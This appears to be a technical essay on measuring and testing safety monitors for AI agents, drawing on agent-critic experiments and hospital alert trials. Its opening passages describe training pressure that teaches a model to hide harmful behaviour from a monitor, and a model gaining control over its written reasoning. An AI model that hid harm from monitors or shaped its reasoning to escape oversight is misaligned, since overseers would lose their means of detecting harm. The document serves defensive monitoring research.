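Suppose a monitor catches 60 of 100 harmful runs, and the developer trains the model until the monitor raises no alarms. If the model has stopped all 60, then 40 harmful runs remain. If it has stopped 30 and changed the other 30 so that the monitor misses them, then 70 remain. In both cases the monitor's TPR on the remaining harmful runs is zero, so the developer can no longer use its alarms to estimate how much harm is left.

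The risk applies to activations as well as text. In Duan's experiments, fine-tuning often changed the model's representations enough to make the probes unreliable, even though it didn't use the probes' scores. Some of that fine-tuning did cover the same subjects as the probes, such as personal information. Training that rewards a low probe score would push the representations specifically towards changes that the probe can't detect. Choosing among versions of a model by their monitor scores has a milder version of this effect, because it favours versions whose harm the monitor misses.

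Developers can limit the damage by keeping at least one monitor, and the labels used to test it, out of training and selection. OpenAI says it keeps the training that teaches its models to respond safely to biology requests separate from its classifiers, so that the two safeguards are less likely to fail together.

Keeping a signal out of training doesn't guarantee it will stay useful. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's written reasoning, yet the model's control over that reasoning grew during training. The company is still investigating why, and has found that the increase correlates with Astra's improved ability to do tasks without written reasoning.

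## Experiments that act on the alarm

A monitor can predict harm accurately and still prevent none of it. The alarm may come too late, the person who receives it may ignore it, or the action it triggers may not work. The action can also ruin runs that would have gone well. Calculations on past runs, including net benefit, can't measure these effects because they depend on assumptions about what an alarm would have achieved. To measure them, an operator has to compare outcomes with and without the alarm on runs that are otherwise alike.

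### A critic that predicts failure and sometimes causes it

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for AI agents. They trained a small language model as a critic that estimates after each step whether the agent will fail its task. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks held out from training.

The researchers then let the critic intervene whenever it put the chance of failure above 60%, up to three times per run. In the "rollback" version, the software undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. In the "append" version, the action went ahead but the agent received a warning that it might be about to fail. The researchers tried each version with the critic's raw probabilities and with recalibrated ones, making four variants.

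They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA (research tasks with web access and other tools) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores, which the critic had not seen in training). The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
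| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best variant performed between 30 percentage points worse and 2.8 points better than no critic. The failures were ordinary ones, such as wrong answers and unfinished chores, and most were common.

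To explain the results, Vasudev and colleagues sort tasks by what happens with and without the critic. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, the results for Qwen-3-8B were:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails without critic | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeds without critic | 11 | 47 |

The critic recovered seven failing runs and disrupted 11 successful ones, so the success rate fell from 58% to 54%. In general,

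change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the share of those failures that the intervention recovers, and d is the share of successes that it disrupts. Here p is 42%, r is 7/42 and d is 11/58. Intervening helps only if p exceeds d/(r + d), which is 53% in this case.

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B had a failure rate of 89%, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is higher, Vasudev and colleagues predicted that intervening would help. In the full test of 202 tasks it apparently did, but by much less than the formula predicts. With the pilot's r and d and the full test's failure rate of 94%, the formula gives a gain of about 8 points, whereas rollback gained only 1 or 2. The pilot's disruption rate was a rough estimate, because only successes can be disrupted and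 the agent succeeded at only about one task in ten. The best variant's gain of 2.8 points is also uncertain, because it is smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect, and Vasudev and colleagues treat it only as evidence of direction.

Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even a perfect critic, which intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, would have raised success on HotPotQA by just 4 to 8 points. When they intervened at random moments, as often as the critic did, Qwen-3-8B answered 49% of questions correctly. It answered 51% correctly when the critic chose the moments at the same threshold, and no threshold they tried brought it back to 57%.

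The losses on HotPotQA all came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have answered correctly straight away. In one case, the question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer immediately, but the critic interrupted, so the agent began a search. The critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1, the share of questions the agent left unanswered rose from 3% to 46%.

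A critic can also have a high AUROC because it predicts which tasks are hard, not because it detects when a run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) argues that these two abilities suit different decisions. Knowing that a task is hard helps an operator decide which model should attempt it, but not when to interrupt a run.

The success rates in this study are more reliable than the recovery and disruption rates. Vasudev and colleagues count 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a clear gain, but no variant raised that agent's success rate on either benchmark. Some recoveries would have happened without a critic, because an agent's choices are partly random. Taking the better of two runs raised Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA by 11 points, so a failed task often succeeds on a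 second attempt. Repeating every task without the critic would show how many recoveries and disruptions come from chance.

### When the failure is rare

The formula gives a recovery and a disruption equal weight. That is reasonable for quiz questions, but preventing a break-in is worth far more than completing one harmless task. The weighted version below is a new calculation for the running example, not a published result:

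change in value = V·p·r − (1 − p)·d

Here p is the share of runs that would be harmful without intervention, r is the share of those harms that the intervention prevents, and d is the share of harmless runs that it spoils. V is the number of spoiled runs that one prevented harm is worth. The change is positive when

V > (1 − p)·d / (p·r)

If p is 1 in 10,000, r is 0.5 and d is 0.001, V has to be at least about 20. In a month with a million runs, the operator would prevent 50 harms and spoil about 1,000 harmless runs. If preventing a harm counted the same as spoiling a harmless run, this intervention would do more damage than good at any harm rate below 0.2%, which is 20 times the operator's rate.

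The monitor's accuracy sets an upper limit on r, which also depends on how often the action works. At the 0.1% FPR, the monitor with the probe catches 45% of harmful runs, so r would be 0.45 if the action always worked and 0.225 if it worked half the time. Similarly, d depends on what happens after a false alarm. Stopping every flagged run at that FPR gives a d of 0.001. If reviewers checked flagged runs first and wrongly stopped one in ten of the harmless ones, d would fall to 0.0001. With r still at 0.5, V would only have to be about 2, plus the cost of the reviews.

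Interventions can also cause harm. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 spoiled runs left something dangerous behind, such as a half-finished change to a customer's database. Those 50 new harms would cancel out the 50 prevented ones.

### Hospital trials of alerts

Hospitals have tested many alerts in randomised trials. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, studied 6,030 patients with a sudden loss of kidney function at six hospitals in the United States. For about half of them, chosen at random, a warning popped up when a clinician opened the patient's record. For the rest, the software logged the same alert without showing it. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the control group had got worse, needed dialysis or died (relative risk 1.02, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.13).

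Poor detection can't explain this result. The software applied the standard definition of kidney injury to blood tests, and only 11 of the patients did not have it. Clinicians responded modestly to the alerts. They ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% in the control group, and recorded the diagnosis for 70%, compared with 63%. They did not consult kidney specialists more often, and the alert gave no advice specific to the patient.

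At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 in the control group (8.6%). Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but only noticed the teaching distinction afterwards, so they treat it as a hypothesis, though chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003). Ethics boards had approved the trial as posing minimal risk and waived patient consent. The outside board monitoring safety during the trial looked at results for all the hospitals together, which made harm at two small ones easy to miss.

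Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore even important alerts because there are so many. The trial generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient. Fatigue may help explain why the alerts did so little good, but the trial provided no direct evidence for it, and the number of other alerts did not account for the extra deaths. If an AI operator's reviewers grew careless after many false alarms and approved a third of the harmful runs they were shown, r would fall by a third even if the monitor stayed the same.

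Another trial, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, had a better result. It tested a warning system that uses machine learning to predict patients' deterioration from nurses' record-keeping. The investigators randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These figures need some caution because the investigators later corrected the trial's results. The trial also provides less information than 60,000 separately randomised patients would, because the investigators randomised whole units.

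Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* that this system led to more unplanned transfers to intensive care and a lower risk of death, so counting transfers as failures would have led to the wrong conclusion. The number of runs an operator stops is just as ambiguous, since it rises both when a monitor prevents more harm and when it interrupts more harmless work.

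Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of hospital surveillance and found no clear effect on deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31, so either a large benefit or a large harm is possible. The reviewers suggest that results may depend on the whole process from alert to response, including who is responsible for acting and whether staff already knew about the problem.

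Seven of the ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reported better outcomes for patients, whereas three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm. A before-and-after study cannot separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Such comparisons would be even less reliable for AI operators, because they often replace their models.

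*For Whom the Bell Tolls* also reanalysed an earlier kidney-alert trial, which had found no overall benefit, to see which patients an alert might help. It identified people whose injury developed slowly. Similarly, the AI runs most worth interrupting may be those where an interruption can still change the result, which are not always the runs with the highest risk.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

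If an operator stops a run after an alarm, nobody learns whether the run would have done harm, so an effective monitor removes the evidence that its alarms were correct. This is worse than verification bias, where the outcome exists and reviewers could still check it.

Suppose the operator judges monitors by the harm that actually occurs, and stopping a run always prevents the harm. At the 0.1% false positive rate, the baseline catches 30 of the 100 harmful runs. The version with the probe catches 45, including 20 that the baseline misses, but it misses five that the baseline catches.

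| Monitor that stops runs | Harms that still occur | Baseline appears to catch | Version with probe appears to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 30 (30%) | 45 (45%) |
| Baseline | 70 | 0 (0%) | 20 (29%) |
| Version with probe | 55 | 5 (9%) | 0 (0%) |

A monitor that acts on its alarms always looks useless compared with one that only records them. If an operator tested the probe silently and then let its alarms trigger interventions, its apparent TPR would fall from 29% to 0% because the interventions would prevent the behaviour it predicted.

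*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this problem for hospital models. When alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the apparent TPR was off by about 40% of its true value and the apparent PPV by about 65%, although the model had not changed. The paper warns that hospitals could respond by abandoning a model that works.

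The opposite error is also possible. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can still rank patients accurately after deployment even though its use harms them. The same could happen when Vasudev and colleagues' critic is used with MiniMax-M2.1. If the critic predicts failure and its interruption causes that failure, the prediction will count as correct.

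AI operators have one advantage over hospitals. When a classifier blocks a tool call, the log still contains the call, so reviewers can label what the agent tried to do. The log doesn't help when the operator stops a run before the agent has attempted anything harmful.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The safest remedy is to run the new monitor silently, as in Anthropic's shadow deployment, while the old one keeps working. This measures the number of alarms and the FPR without adding any risk. But the outcomes of runs the old monitor stops are still unknown, as in the table's second row, and a silent trial provides no information about r or d. The trial also becomes awkward when the new monitor flags something that looks dangerous, because staff who see the alarm will want to step in.

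Random assignment avoids these problems. Each time a run crosses the threshold, the software decides at random whether to act or only log the alarm. The comparison needs relatively little traffic because it covers only flagged runs, 4.3% of which are harmful with the probe added. If acting halves the harm among flagged runs, the operator needs about 2,100 flagged runs, or two months of alarms, for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. Assigning all runs at random, flagged or not, would take about 5.5 million runs, or five and a half months.

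About 45 harmful runs in the log-only group would go ahead. This is acceptable only where the operator can contain the harm, for example by having agents work on a copy of a system and holding their changes for approval. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly argues that switching off an AI judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard, so the hospital should first verify that the fallback works.

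An operator could instead keep a small random group permanently free of intervention. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) compares such groups to the control arms of clinical trials. Ansari and colleagues object that once an alert is part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. A small group also provides little information when harm is rare. If the operator did not respond to 5% of alarms, only about two harmful runs a month would go ahead, too few for the operator to notice if the monitor got worse.

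Where no real harm is acceptable, developers can use replay. They restore a saved run to the moment of the alarm in a simulated copy of its environment, then let it continue many times with the intervention and many times without. If 12 of 20 continuations without the intervention end in harm, the estimated risk at that moment is 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. Vasudev and colleagues used a simpler version, running each task from the start with and without the critic.

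Replay has serious limits. Developers can't restore the people and websites an agent was dealing with, so they have to simulate them. A model may behave differently if it infers that they may be simulated. Reviewers who take part in a replay also know that nothing is at stake.

Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction instead. They estimate how much the alerts change what clinicians do and how much those actions change outcomes, then calculate how often the outcome would have occurred without the alerts. In their simulations, the corrected TPR and PPV closely matched the true values. However, analysts must know every factor that affects both the decision to intervene and the outcome, and they can't test whether they have missed one. For an AI monitor, these factors would include whatever made a reviewer suspicious enough to stop one flagged run and not another.

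### Randomising the added signal

A trial that compares a monitor that includes the probe with no monitor tests the whole system, and a good result could be due entirely to the baseline. To test the probe, a trial should give both groups the baseline, the same reviewers, the same actions and about the same number of alarms, and vary only whether the probe contributes to the risk score. Some hospital trials similarly keep an existing warning score in both groups.

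The two versions will treat most runs identically, and those runs say nothing about the probe. A more efficient trial therefore randomises only the runs on which they disagree:

1. Score every run with both versions.
2. If both flag a run, act on it. If neither does, let it continue.
3. If only one flags it, choose at random which version to follow.
4. Compare the harm and the spoiled work between the disputed runs assigned to each version.

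Suppose again that adding the probe catches 20 harmful runs a month that would otherwise be missed, but misses five that would otherwise be caught. Suppose also that each version raises 1,000 false alarms a month, half of them on the same runs as the other version, and that acting on an alarm prevents half of the harms. The versions would then disagree on about 1,025 runs a month, and a trial that randomised only these disputed runs would need about ten months for an 80% chance of detecting the probe's benefit. A trial that randomly assigned all runs to one version or the other would need almost four years, because harm in the undisputed runs would add noise to the comparison.

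Ten months may still be longer than a model stays in service. Contained tests in which harm is more common would be quicker, but their results might not carry over to ordinary traffic.

This design also lets some runs go ahead that the baseline would have flagged. An operator who can't accept that could act on every baseline alarm and randomise only the extra alarms from the probe. The group with the probe would then get more alarms, so any benefit might come from having more alarms and not from the probe. To check this, the operator can add a third group and lower the baseline's threshold there until it produces the same number of extra alarms.

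Reviewers shouldn't know which version raised an alarm, or they may take one kind more seriously. They may also learn from the probe's alarms to recognise harm in runs assigned to the baseline, which would make the two versions look more alike. Wilson and colleagues faced the same risk, because the same clinicians treated patients in both groups. Assigning each review team to a single version would limit this learning across versions, but a trial with six teams has only six independent units, however many runs they review.
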